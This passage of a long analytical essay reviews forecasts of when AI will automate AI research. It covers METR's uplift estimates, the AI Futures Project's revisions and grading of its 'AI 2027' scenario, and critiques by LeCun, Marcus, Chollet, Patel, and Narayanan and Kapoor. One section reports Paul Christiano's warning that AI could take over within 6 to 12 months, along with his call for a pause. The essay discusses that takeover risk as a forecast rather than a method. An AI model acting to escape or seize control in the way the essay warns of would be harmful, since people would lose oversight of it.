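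Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20 for an AC. That takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. Raising the requirement to 32, the full model's median value, adds less than four months, so the date would not move very far even if 20 is a guess, as critics might argue.

The current uplift is a bigger problem because estimates of it differ widely. In April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4, which would bring the date forward to September 2027. METR's repeat of its developer trial found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR considered too low. Starting from 1.2 gives May 2029, and 1.04 gives early 2030.

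The doubling time also relies on self-reports. The uplift that staff reported in Anthropic's surveys rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the excess over 1 doubled about every two months. Kokotajlo adjusted this to about 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview was above the company's long-term trend, then settled on five months after considering the views of colleagues he respects. The doubling time is still right if staff overestimate the excess by a constant proportion, but it is too short if that proportion has grown as the tools improved.

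The other new method uses revenue. The leading company's annual revenue has risen about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and the model extends this relationship to the revenue that the forecasters associate with an AC. They have to guess that figure, and revenue also depends on prices and on how much compute a company reserves for customers.

Kokotajlo found it reassuring that time horizons, uplift and revenue gave him nearly the same date, since he had chosen the inputs without calculating the results first. But this is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent forecasts would be, because the same person chose all the inputs and the same model converts each into a date, using the same assumptions about future compute and staff.

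The August version also accounted for the time it takes to train a new model with better algorithms, which made extremely fast takeoffs less likely. The forecasters also clarified their question, so their dates from then on assumed that companies go as fast as is technically feasible. Some of them had previously been unsure whether to allow for government intervention.

### Why the dates moved to 2027

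On 10 November 2026, five days after METR's report, Lifland and colleagues published a forecast that SAR would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work (TED-AI) would arrive before 2028. They named METR's report as the biggest reason for changing their forecasts.

METR estimated that the pace of progress had doubled and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the increase. From this, Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. In the *AI 2027* scenario, AI doesn't have that much effect until five months later. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive one, had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November.

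They then estimated the arrival of SAR in several ways:

| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Research taste keeps improving at its recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| Each ECI point adds more to research speed than the last | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's shares of work at each automation level keep changing as they have | Late 2027 |
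| Tom Davidson's simple model, if software progress sustains itself | During 2027 |
| Staff's self-reported uplift keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |

The earliest date comes from discarding all simulated histories that don't match METR's estimate. Fewer than 4% of the histories reached a speed-up of 1.7, so this date depends on a small group in which AI improves unusually fast. When Lifland and colleagues also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026, the date moved later, because the histories that met both conditions grow more slowly than most of the others that reach 1.7 by November.

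This filtering treats METR's estimate as exact, but METR wouldn't have been surprised by a total acceleration of only 1.3. If AI caused 80% of that, its own effect would be about 1.24. If we trust the August model and start with a 4% chance that AI's effect is at least 1.7, METR's findings would have to be 24 times as likely with an effect that large as with a smaller one to raise the chance to 50%. Lifland and colleagues instead suspect that the model was wrong, but their preliminary search for the mistake reached no firm conclusion.

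The forecast also depends heavily on research taste. In the typical history that passes the filter, AI already had the taste of a median researcher in September 2026. In August, one of the forecasters, Brendan Halstead, cited early, unpublished results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched "expert humans" on research decisions that can be checked. But in November, AI did badly when METR tested it on designing new evaluations. If AI's taste is good only where results can be checked quickly, SAR will take longer than the model predicts.

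Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepted much of METR's report but rejected the conclusion about TED-AI. People who expect AGI late often agree that AI could automate AI research, but they think data from other fields will then be the bottleneck. METR measured progress only in AI research, so its report shouldn't change their minds about that bottleneck. Tadepalli also thinks more compute for experiments probably caused some of Anthropic's acceleration, and METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule this out. This objection also matters for SAR, because if the added compute for experiments explains half of the acceleration, AI's own effect falls from 1.7 to less than 1.5.

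The step from a SAR to TED-AI is a weakness in the forecast. The December description of the model calls its conversion from research ability to general ability "very rough". An upper figure of 65% for TED-AI before 2028 depends on both a SAR in 2027 and a quick spread of its abilities to law, medicine and other office work. The evidence for a SAR in 2027 is much better than the evidence for that quick spread.

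### Grading the scenario

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project published its first grades for the predictions in *AI 2027*. They implied that events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's speed. In August the project raised its estimate to 70–90%, depending on which measures it used and how it combined them. If the pace stayed at 75%, an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027.

The average hides large differences. In the early grades, revenue was at 80% of its predicted level, but AI's uplift to research was at only 17%. In the scenario, uplift produces the intelligence explosion, and high revenue or large data centres can't make up for a shortfall in uplift. The August grades also left out older predictions and one about Chinese compute that had too little data.

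In August the project judged that the scenario had accurately described coding automation in early 2026. The scenario also predicted that China's government would bring the country's AI companies together in mid-2026 and give compute a high priority, but the project saw no sign of this. The predicted rise in public concern about AI in a survey didn't happen either, and this was the largest error among the graded measures.

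By November, AI's effect on research was ahead of the scenario by METR's estimate, though the first grades had placed it far behind. Some of that change is real progress, but such a large change also shows how uncertain the measurements are. Naam grades the scenario more harshly because the time horizons he estimated inside OpenAI are much shorter than *AI 2027* projected. Both assessments could be right if AI now helps researchers a great deal but they still have to break projects into short pieces for it.

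### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano, who had advised Cotra on her 2020 report, gave an even more urgent forecast in November 2026. He presented it over three days in a series that Zvi calls the Hinton lectures. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes him as seeing "a reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster kills very large numbers of people or the government is overthrown. Christiano sits on OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself.

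In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said that AI progress was on course to become very rapid very soon, and that AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. He called for a pause until companies are much better at aligning AI with human intentions and at securing their systems. Slower progress or better safeguards would therefore reduce the danger he describes.

The forecast is surprising because Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018) is a well-known defence of slow takeoff, which he defined as the world economy doubling within four years before it first doubles within one. Output has grown far more slowly than that, so an AI takeover in 2027 would come before the gradual boom he expected. Mother Jones describes the fear of an overthrow by May as an outlier even among people who worry about such risks, most of whom think the danger is more likely to be a few years away. "A reasonable chance"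 could mean 5% or 30%, so the forecast will be hard to grade if nothing happens.

### What the revisions show

The AI Futures Project has moved its forecast dates both later and earlier. The table gives median dates for milestones that get harder from an automated coder (AC) to a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), so the rows aren't directly comparable.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
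| April 2025 | AGI in 2028 | Superhuman coder in 2030 |
| December 2025 | AC in late 2029 | AC in early 2032 |
| April 2026 | AC in mid-2028 | AC in mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | SAR around the end of 2028 | SAR around 2030 |
| November 2026 | SAR in 2027 | SAR in 2027 |

The published forecasts have included Halstead's since August, when he gave a 60% chance of an AC by January 2030. He too now expects SAR in 2027. After newspapers reported the December dates as a delay, AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* replied that the articles contained substantial errors.

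Frequent changes are not a fault in themselves. Forecasters who can predict the direction of their next revision should already have made it, and these revisions have gone in both directions. Kokotajlo also said in December 2025 that he would expect AGI sooner if benchmark trends kept their pace and company revenue at least quadrupled in 2026. He thought a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not, and when it didn't come, he moved his dates earlier.

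The size of the last change is harder to defend. In December 2025, Lifland gave a 10% chance of full coding automation by about mid-2027. Eleven months later, he thought a more demanding milestone would probably arrive by the end of 2027. If a forecaster's probabilities are accurate, at most one in five of their 10% forecasts should ever rise to 50%, because otherwise more than 10% of the predicted events would happen. Lifland's revision was therefore unusual, but it isn't enough to show that his earlier forecast was unreasonable.

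The evidence against the model is stronger. Its outputs changed in December mainly because the forecasters had found mistakes in the old version, which they said affected their views more than new data did. The biggest correction lowered the model's estimate of how much AI helps research before it can do all the coding. METR's estimate then suggested that AI was already helping more than the uncorrected scenario had assumed. The old model may have been closer on this point only because of its errors, but the new one was badly wrong less than three months after its August revision.

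The forecasters have responded sensibly to evidence, but the model they rely on is still unstable. Their agreement on 2027 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they all changed their forecasts in the same week, mainly in response to the same report.

We may learn fairly soon whether they were right. If AI's effect on progress rose from 1.2 in May 2026 to 1.7 in November, its excess over 1 grew by a factor of 3.5 in six months. Another six months of growth at that rate would bring the effect to about 3.4 by May 2027. If METR repeated its study then and still found about 1.7, SAR in 2027 would look unlikely. A deliberate slowdown would make the test inconclusive. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI have supported Dario Amodei's call for one.

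## Forecasts that human-level AI needs a new method

The AI Futures Project expects today's methods, improved with AI's help, to reach and then exceed human level. Several prominent researchers have argued that these methods lack something essential that more compute, data and training won't supply. If they are right, we can't predict from benchmark trends when human-level AI will arrive, because the date depends on when someone discovers what is missing.

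Their target is the large language model (LLM), which learns first by predicting the next word of a text, then through reinforcement learning.

### Predicting the physical world

Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports that Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, considers LLMs a dead end. LeCun left Meta, where he had been chief AI scientist, in November 2025 and founded AMI, a start-up that builds "world models", which predict how a situation will change if the AI takes a particular action.

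Yann LeCun argues that language is unusually easy to learn because it consists of a limited set of symbols, whereas the physical world is continuous and much of its detail is unpredictable. In an interview reported in 鉅亨網's *圖靈獎得主楊立昆給出AI模型的下一步！重砲批判LLM*, he says LLMs can describe an action's consequences by repeating patterns in text, but can't simulate them. He says they also can't plan properly, because they favour text that sounds like a good plan without working out how the plan would change the world. For example, when asked whether to walk to a car wash 100 metres away, many models recommend walking because it is close, and don't account for the need to get the car there.

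LeCun's alternative predicts an abstract description of what will happen next and ignores most of the detail. Someone who pushes a full, open bottle knows that it may fall over, but doesn't need to predict how the light will move across it. An AI could use such predictions to compare possible actions and choose the one that leads closest to its goal. 鉅亨網 describes a small version from March 2026, LeWorldModel, which succeeded 96% of the time on simple control tasks and planned up to nearly 50 times faster than existing methods. In October, LeCun and Randall Balestriero claimed that a small model had formed a better picture of the world than an LLM 660 times its size, according to Cadot's *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve* (2026). These results suggest that the approach is efficient, but don't show that it leads to general intelligence.

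Some of LeCun's arguments against LLMs have failed. He has argued that errors accumulate as a model writes. If each token has an independent chance *e* of taking the answer irretrievably off course, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability

$$P = (1-e)^n$$

With a per-token error rate *e* of 0.1%, a 1,000-token answer is correct 37% of the time and a 10,000-token answer almost never. But AI agents can now produce 500,000 tokens in a single piece of research. By this formula, they would need an error rate below about one in 700,000 to succeed half the time. They much more likely make many mistakes and correct them, which the formula doesn't account for. LeCun also said in early 2022 that even a "GPT-5000" wouldn't learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. GPT-3.5 could answer such questions by the end of that year.

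LeCun's claim about physical skills is still open. When Elon Musk said in November 2026 that superintelligence had arrived, LeCun replied that no car can yet drive itself everywhere, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours. He added that no robot comes close to what an 8-year-old can do without training. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) quotes readers who objected that teenagers also have 17 years of earlier experience and that driverless taxis already carry passengers. The first objection is fair, but it partly supports LeCun, since he wants AI to acquire that kind of general experience before it learns particular tasks.

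In 2024 he wrote that human-level AI would take several years, if not a decade. His latest dated prediction is that by early 2027 everyone will recognise the need for a new approach, though nobody will necessarily have one. That level of agreement looks very unlikely after the results of autumn 2026. His claim that a new approach is needed would be weakened considerably if a robot running on an LLM-based model could do unfamiliar chores in unfamiliar homes after a few hours' practice. Good performance on one chore would be weaker evidence, because a company could collect huge numbers of demonstrations of it.

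### Rules that hold outside the training data

Gary Marcus, who objected that METR's 50% success rate is a low bar, expects neural networks to remain unreliable because of how they generalise. In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), he describes a simple network trained to copy binary numbers using only even ones, which all end in 0. When given an odd number, the network still ends its answer in 0, because no training example ended in 1. A person would infer the rule "the output equals the input" and apply it to any number.

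LLMs learn from so much text that far fewer questions fall outside their training data. Marcus thinks LLMs will still fail unpredictably on unusual cases and invent facts, however much data they get. He wants to combine neural networks with symbolic software, which applies explicit rules.

In 2022 Gary Marcus wrote that deep learning was "hitting a wall". If he meant that progress would soon stop, he was wrong. Reliability remains a problem, since AI systems still seem to reach near-perfect success rates only on tasks that take people very little time.

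Marcus has also made testable predictions. In 2022 he offered Musk a $100,000 bet on five tasks that he thought AI would not be able to do in 2029:

- explain what is happening in a film
- answer questions about a novel
- cook competently in an unfamiliar kitchen
- reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language
- turn any published mathematical proof into a form that a computer can check

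He would concede if AI could do three of them. The cooking task needs a capable robot, but the other four don't, so he could lose without any progress in robotics. In September 2026 he still disputed that GPT-6 Astra was AGI, according to Expansión's *AGI has arrived*.

### Learning unfamiliar tasks

François Chollet, a co-founder of the ARC Prize Foundation, argues that skill is a poor measure of intelligence because developers can produce skill with enough training data. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns tasks it hasn't prepared for.

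His first test, now called ARC-AGI-1, is a set of puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Scores rose little as language models grew, from 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 to about 5% for GPT-4o in 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 76%.

Chollet was therefore right that bigger pretraining runs alone wouldn't solve his puzzles. But he also said in June 2024 that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years, partly by drawing so much attention to LLMs. That claim looks wrong, because developers built the reasoning models on LLMs. In 2025 he shortened his own AGI estimate from about ten years to about five, which puts it around 2030.

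ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small video games without instructions. A player has to discover the controls and the goal, then win without using many more moves than a person would. People can solve every game. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the best AI score at launch was 0.5%. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% with the same kind of harness, the software that connects a model to the games.

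The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) also reports a score of 99.9% on a harness that uses OpenAI's own software to manage the model's context, the text it can refer to while it works. The model was the same, so the extra 37 points came from the software around it. A standard harness can greatly understate what a model can do. Only the 62.7% is comparable with the 0.5% from March, since earlier models might also have done better with software designed for them.

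The higher score matters for Chollet's argument because it shows that an LLM-based system can learn unfamiliar games without changing its parameters, provided it keeps good track of what it has found out. Engineers added the memory system it needed without inventing a new way of learning. But this memory system may work less well outside games, and OpenAI may have trained the model on similar games. The foundation doesn't claim that the result makes Astra AGI.

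AI systems took about five years to beat ARC-AGI-1 and about six months to beat ARC-AGI-3. Chollet has said we will have AGI when nobody can design tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. His claim that AI still learns less efficiently than people would look much weaker if a leading model matched untrained people on a completely new kind of test the day the test was released.

### New results in mathematics

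Open problems in mathematics test whether AI can find new knowledge, because their solutions aren't in the training data. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, OpenAI announced in May 2026 that an LLM had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among *n* points can be exactly one unit apart. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, one of seven Millennium Prize Problems that each carry a $1 million award. In October, it released 722 manuscripts at once.

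On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which describes how prime numbers are distributed. He published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The organisations behind Lean and its mathematics library certified it the next day. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two independent tools confirmed that the proof was of the right statement, and separate programs then checked the proof. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) adds that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors.

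The proof is therefore very likely correct, although the certification covers only the original hypothesis and not the generalised version that Alpöge also claims. Nobody, including Alpöge, fully understands the proof yet. Zvi reports that Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten it to 76,000 lines. The Clay Mathematics Institute hasn't decided whether to award the prize, and its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

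Outside checks of the other results are less complete or less well documented. OpenAI supplied Lean proofs for many of the October manuscripts but warned that the others could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). In November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result. If correct, their result supports OpenAI's conclusion, but it doesn't show that OpenAI's proof is correct.

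A week before a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was announced, forecasters on Metaculus expected one in 2035. Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* also quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who had said 35 days earlier that the problem needed "something beyond current AI" and suggested 2050.

Claude worked with Alpöge, who chose to combine two ideas that had worked together in a simpler setting and found the right place to apply them. He says Claude then "far outpaced" him. They also started from an OpenAI result of 6 October, a weaker version of the hypothesis. Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* (2026) calls that result an important stepping stone. The proof is strong evidence that AI can make major technical discoveries once an expert has chosen the problem and a promising direction, but much weaker evidence that AI can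 choose them itself. Ord, quoted in Patel (2026), *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find new fields of mathematics.

These results make it hard to argue that neural networks can only recombine what is close to their training data. Marcus can reply that Lean is symbolic software, so the work combined neural networks with symbolic tools, as he recommends. The work also suggests that AI is close to doing the proof task in his bet, though the bet requires AI to handle any published proof, and Claude had helped to write this one.

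LLM progress is weaker evidence against LeCun's position, because he already gives LLMs a role in code, mathematics and paperwork, where people reason in language. In March 2026 he accepted that they were becoming very good at code but said this was "not going to lead to human-level intelligence at all", according to The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*. But code and mathematics make up much of AI research. LLMs that excel at both might help to invent the world models he thinks we need, so he could be right that a new method is needed and still overestimate how long human-level AI will take.

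### Learning on the job

People get better at a new job for months, but an LLM's parameters stay fixed once its training ends. In an essay on when AGI will arrive, Dwarkesh Patel (2025) compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving written notes to the next. No student would learn to play from the notes, however good they were.

Developers can't simply keep training a model on each day's work, because new training changes the parameters that hold older knowledge and can suddenly erase that knowledge. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that the brain avoids it by storing new memories quickly in the hippocampus while the neocortex changes gradually.

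A model can also keep new information in its context. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, compares the context to working memory and the parameters to a hazy recollection of something read long ago. In the interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (October 2025), Patel calculated that Meta's Llama 3 stores about 0.07 bits in its parameters for each token of training text, but 320 kilobytes for each token in its context. That is 35 million times as much, so a context that kept growing for years would be impractical. Summaries take up less space but lose detail. Patel found that Claude Code sometimes undid improvements because its summary had left out the reason for them.

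Karpathy said in that interview that agents "just don't work" and would need about a decade before they could replace an employee or intern. He based that estimate on intuition from about 15 years in the field. By December he was leaving 80% of his programming to agents, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* (2026). Within months, his claim that agents don't work no longer held, at least for programming. In May 2026 he joined Anthropic to use Claude to speed up pretraining research. He doesn't seem to have given a new date for AGI. In October 2026 he wrote that most professionals still saw "only a modest uplift", while a few experienced "the vertigo of the curve going vertical", according to Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents*. An agent that could replace an intern and learn a company's work over several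 months would be evidence against the rest of his forecast.

In June 2025, Patel gave even odds that AI would be able to do a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and to learn any white-collar job as well as a person does by 2032. He later added that AI improves fastest at tasks it can "grind", meaning that thousands of copies can attempt them from the same starting point. Patel's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* gives this as the reason AI got better at programming faster than at using websites. A thousand agents can each work on a copy of the same program, but an online shop would block them if they all tried to check out. Nobody can run the same election a thousand times either. People can learn such tasks because they need far fewer examples, and Patel estimates that LLMs in training learn about a millionth as efficiently as people do.

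AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied to the 2025 essay that this is a difference of degree. Current AI is worse than people at judging its own work and learns less from each attempt, but it is improving at both. Amodei has been more optimistic, saying in August 2025 that continual learning might be easier than it seems, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026.

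On 13 November 2026, Patel announced that he now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027. Earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least "the better part of a decade" away. Progress in mathematics was one of his main reasons for the change, because he thinks AI research resembles mathematics.

Patel came to expect that AI researchers would find the missing methods sooner. Kokotajlo had made the same argument in reply to the 2025 essay, saying that if AI takes over AI research in 2028, a discovery that might otherwise have come in 2032 could come later in 2028. Patel still did not conclude that LLMs had learned to learn on the job. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he said that AI was still worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 couldn't be his video editor even though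 it could solve Millennium Prize problems.

This works only if AI researchers can measure progress towards the missing ability. Cindy Wu objected that defining a good measure is most of the work. Patel answered that good measures already exist, such as how fast an AI masters a video game it has never seen. But ARC-AGI-3 measures something close to that, and GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% without becoming a good video editor. Wu's objection therefore looks strong for continual learning, even if other parts of AI research are easy to measure.

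More demanding games would be a better test. Ege Erdil, whose median date for full automation is now 2040, expects AI to be able to beat any game on the online store Steam by the end of 2027, according to Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. If AI could do this with about as much practice as people need, the claim that LLMs can't learn efficiently from experience would be much harder to defend. An AI video editor that learned its employer's preferences over six months, without special training from its developer, would answer Patel's original complaint.

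## AI as Normal Technology and the case for slow change

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that even if researchers found every method AI still lacks, the economy might take decades to change in response. The Knight First Amendment Institute published the essay two weeks after *AI 2027* came out. Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" to include technologies as important as electricity and the internet. They expect AI to change society about as gradually as those did, with people staying in control of it.

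### Four stages between a discovery and its effects

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a new AI method to its effect on society into four stages, each with its own speed limit. The examples in the table come from Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, for a talk at the World Bank.

| Stage | Example | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|
| Inventing methods | Large language models | Research, and data from real use |
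| Building products | An AI code editor | Making a capable model dependable |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Learning new tools and habits |
| Adaptation | Software tailored to each user | Changing organisations, laws and professions |

Suppose it takes two years to invent a method, three to build a dependable product, five for people to learn to use it and fifteen for organisations to rearrange their work around it. The full effect then takes 25 years, and would still take more than 23 if AI made invention ten times faster. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor therefore say that people shouldn't adopt their view because a new model disappoints, or reject it because of a breakthrough.

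Adaptation is the hardest stage to speed up because it often requires many people to change together. Narayanan and Kapoor point to air traffic control, which still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century although everyone can see the harm caused by the delay. AI also tends to speed up work that wasn't causing the delay. If it finds promising drugs faster, patients still have to wait for clinical trials. If lawyers on both sides of a case use it to write more, the case may not finish any sooner because each side has more to answer.

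### How long factories took to use electricity well

Factory electrification is the standard example of such a delay. New York and London had generating stations by 1881, but according to History News Network, an observer in 1900 would have found little evidence that electricity was making business more efficient. The economic historian Paul David explained why in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), when economists were puzzled that computers had done so little for productivity.

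A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which drove every machine through shafts and belts. Owners stacked the machines on several floors to keep them close to the engine. When electricity arrived, many owners replaced the engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts, the belts and the building.

The large gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, usually on one floor, and run only the ones they needed. But this required a new kind of factory, and the old ones still worked. *The dynamo the computer and ChatGPT* quotes David's explanation that replacing them was unprofitable.

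In 1899, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery, and they didn't reach half until about 1920. Productivity in US manufacturing grew about 5 percentage points a year faster in the 1920s than in the decade before. David found that the spread of electric motors could statistically account for about half of that increase. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, call the roughly three decades before the surge a "productivity pause".

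A company that gives its staff a chatbot and changes nothing else may gain only a little, as factories did when they replaced steam engines with electric motors but kept the old belts and shafts. To gain much more, it may have to change who does each job, who checks the results and who is responsible for mistakes.

Still, we can infer little about how long AI will take from the forty years that electricity took. Companies don't have to replace their buildings to use AI, and they can try a new model the day it comes out. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this removes one source of delay, but think it makes the whole process only slightly faster. The economist Paul Krugman considers electrification a good example but would give equal weight to two other episodes: the productivity boom after the Second World War, which happened without radical new technologies, and the boom from information technology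 in the 1990s and 2000s, which ended disappointingly early.

### Capability, power and superintelligence

Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish an AI's capability from its power, which they define as the ability to change its environment. An AI might diagnose illnesses better than any doctor and still have no power to treat anyone, because it can't order tests or prescribe drugs until hospitals and the law allow it. Its developer can't obtain those permissions by improving the model. Narayanan and Kapoor think people should keep such limits in place, and they expect controlling AI to become a growing part of most jobs.

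Narayanan and Kapoor call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". The usual picture places animals, people and future machines on one scale of intelligence, with the human position fixed by biology. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people today can do far more than their distant ancestors with much the same brains, because they have better knowledge and tools. In their view, AI is one of those tools, and people using it become more capable as it improves. The fair comparison is therefore between AI alone and people with AI.

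Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, objected that evolution never selected people for skills such as forecasting, so we have no reason to think humans are close to the best possible performance. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that they meant trained teams with good data and simple software. They think such teams already predict elections almost as well as possible, given the role of chance. Calculating much more than a person can gives a computer a decisive advantage in chess, but they don't expect it to help nearly as much in forecasting.

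"AI as Normal Technology" compares AI alone with people who use AI. This comparison is useful only while the people contribute something. If AI alone did as well as people with AI, their access to it would make little difference. Levent Alpöge's work with Claude on the Riemann hypothesis falls between these two cases. The paper also objects to placing intelligence on a single scale, but that objection doesn't rule out superintelligence as this debate usually defines it. AI could be much better than the best humans at almost every cognitive task without all those tasks measuring one underlying quantity.

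### Use, output and revenue

Narayanan and Kapoor warn against treating access to AI as evidence that people use it much. According to Narayanan's slides, about 40% of US adults used generative AI in 2024, but only for 0.5–3.5% of all work hours. Almost a year after OpenAI added reasoning models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users chose them on a given day. OpenAI then released GPT-5, which switches to reasoning automatically, and use of reasoning models rose dramatically. Developers can therefore easily remove some barriers to adoption, so low use at one time is a poor guide to use over the next few years.

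More recent data on companies show steady but fairly slow adoption. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) and *AI and Employment* (Alex Tabarrok, 2026) cite a US Census survey in which the share of firms using AI rose from about 18% in November 2025 to 22% in July 2026. The share will reach half of firms around the end of 2029 if it follows an S-curve with a ceiling of 100%, or in early 2031 if it keeps rising in a straight line. Either would be quick compared with the adoption of electric motors. But the survey counts a firm that uses AI for one minor job the same as a firm that has reorganised everything around it, so these dates don't indicate when firms will have adapted to AI.

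Software is a better test because programmers adopted AI early. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads didn't increase to match.

A standard formula shows how this could happen. If coding takes up a fraction *f* of the work on a release and becomes *s* times as fast, the whole release becomes faster by a factor of

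$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

An increase of 180% means that *s* is 2.8. Releases then rise by 30% if coding was originally about 36% of the work. Even if AI made coding instantaneous, releases would rise by only 56% unless design, testing and approval also sped up. This calculation treats coding activity as a measure of speed, which could overstate the speedup because some of the extra code may be of little use. The missing downloads suggest another limit, which is the time users have to try new software.

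Few of these gains have clearly reached company accounts. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that 40% of companies with annual revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on earnings stayed at 37%. This fits the idea that companies adopt a technology well before they learn to profit from it. The unchanged share is weak evidence that the benefits have stopped growing, because a company whose gain rose from 0.1% to 5% of earnings would count the same in both years.

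AI companies' revenue has grown much faster than any of these measures. Todd calculates that the combined revenue of the leading companies, not counting Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In early 2026 it was growing 8-fold a year. Even at the 2025 rate, revenue would nearly triple in eight months, whereas the number of US firms using AI rose by about a fifth in the eight months to July. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because revenue also comes from consumers and other countries. But much of the growth probably comes from existing customers using AI far more heavily, which a survey that only counts users wouldn't measure.

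In August 2026, Reuters put Anthropic's annualised revenue at over $65 billion and The Business Times put OpenAI's at over $40 billion. Together that is still less than 0.1% of world output. If their combined revenue grew 3.2-fold a year, it would reach 10% of today's world output, about what the world spends on health care, in late 2030. At 8-fold a year, it would get there in late 2028. Narayanan and Kapoor's account implies that growth will slow long before then, as AI companies run out of customers who can use AI heavily without reorganising their work. If revenue keeps at least tripling every year until 2030, it will be hard to argue that slow adoption is holding AI back.

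### An AI company as its own customer

The main reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that an AI company can automate its own research without waiting for anyone else to adopt AI. Its staff are already expert users, it needs few outside permissions, and it can reorganise whenever it likes. FAI's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) predicts that each leading company's effective workforce will grow within a year or two from thousands of people to hundreds of thousands of workers, nearly all of them AI. Alexander was surprised that *AI as Normal Technology* had barely discussed this possibility. The *AI 2027* scenario depends on automated AI research, because its AI becomes superintelligent before most of the economy has changed.

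Anthropic's experience shows how quickly one organisation can adapt. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) describes staff copying short pieces of code out of chatbots in 2023–2025, then using agents that wrote and edited whole files in 2025–2026. Only about a year later, METR estimated that the company had roughly doubled its pace of progress. The change took far less time than the decades in the factory example. But Anthropic is a young company applying its own product to work it understands unusually well, so a hospital or a ministry would probably take much longer.

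Narayanan and Kapoor answered that AI improving itself wouldn't lead to superintelligence, because many of the obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI lie outside the AI. A better training method doesn't reveal what goes wrong when an AI works in a hospital. In their view, developers can learn that only by putting systems to use, which takes time. They conceded in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI achieved recursive self-improvement.

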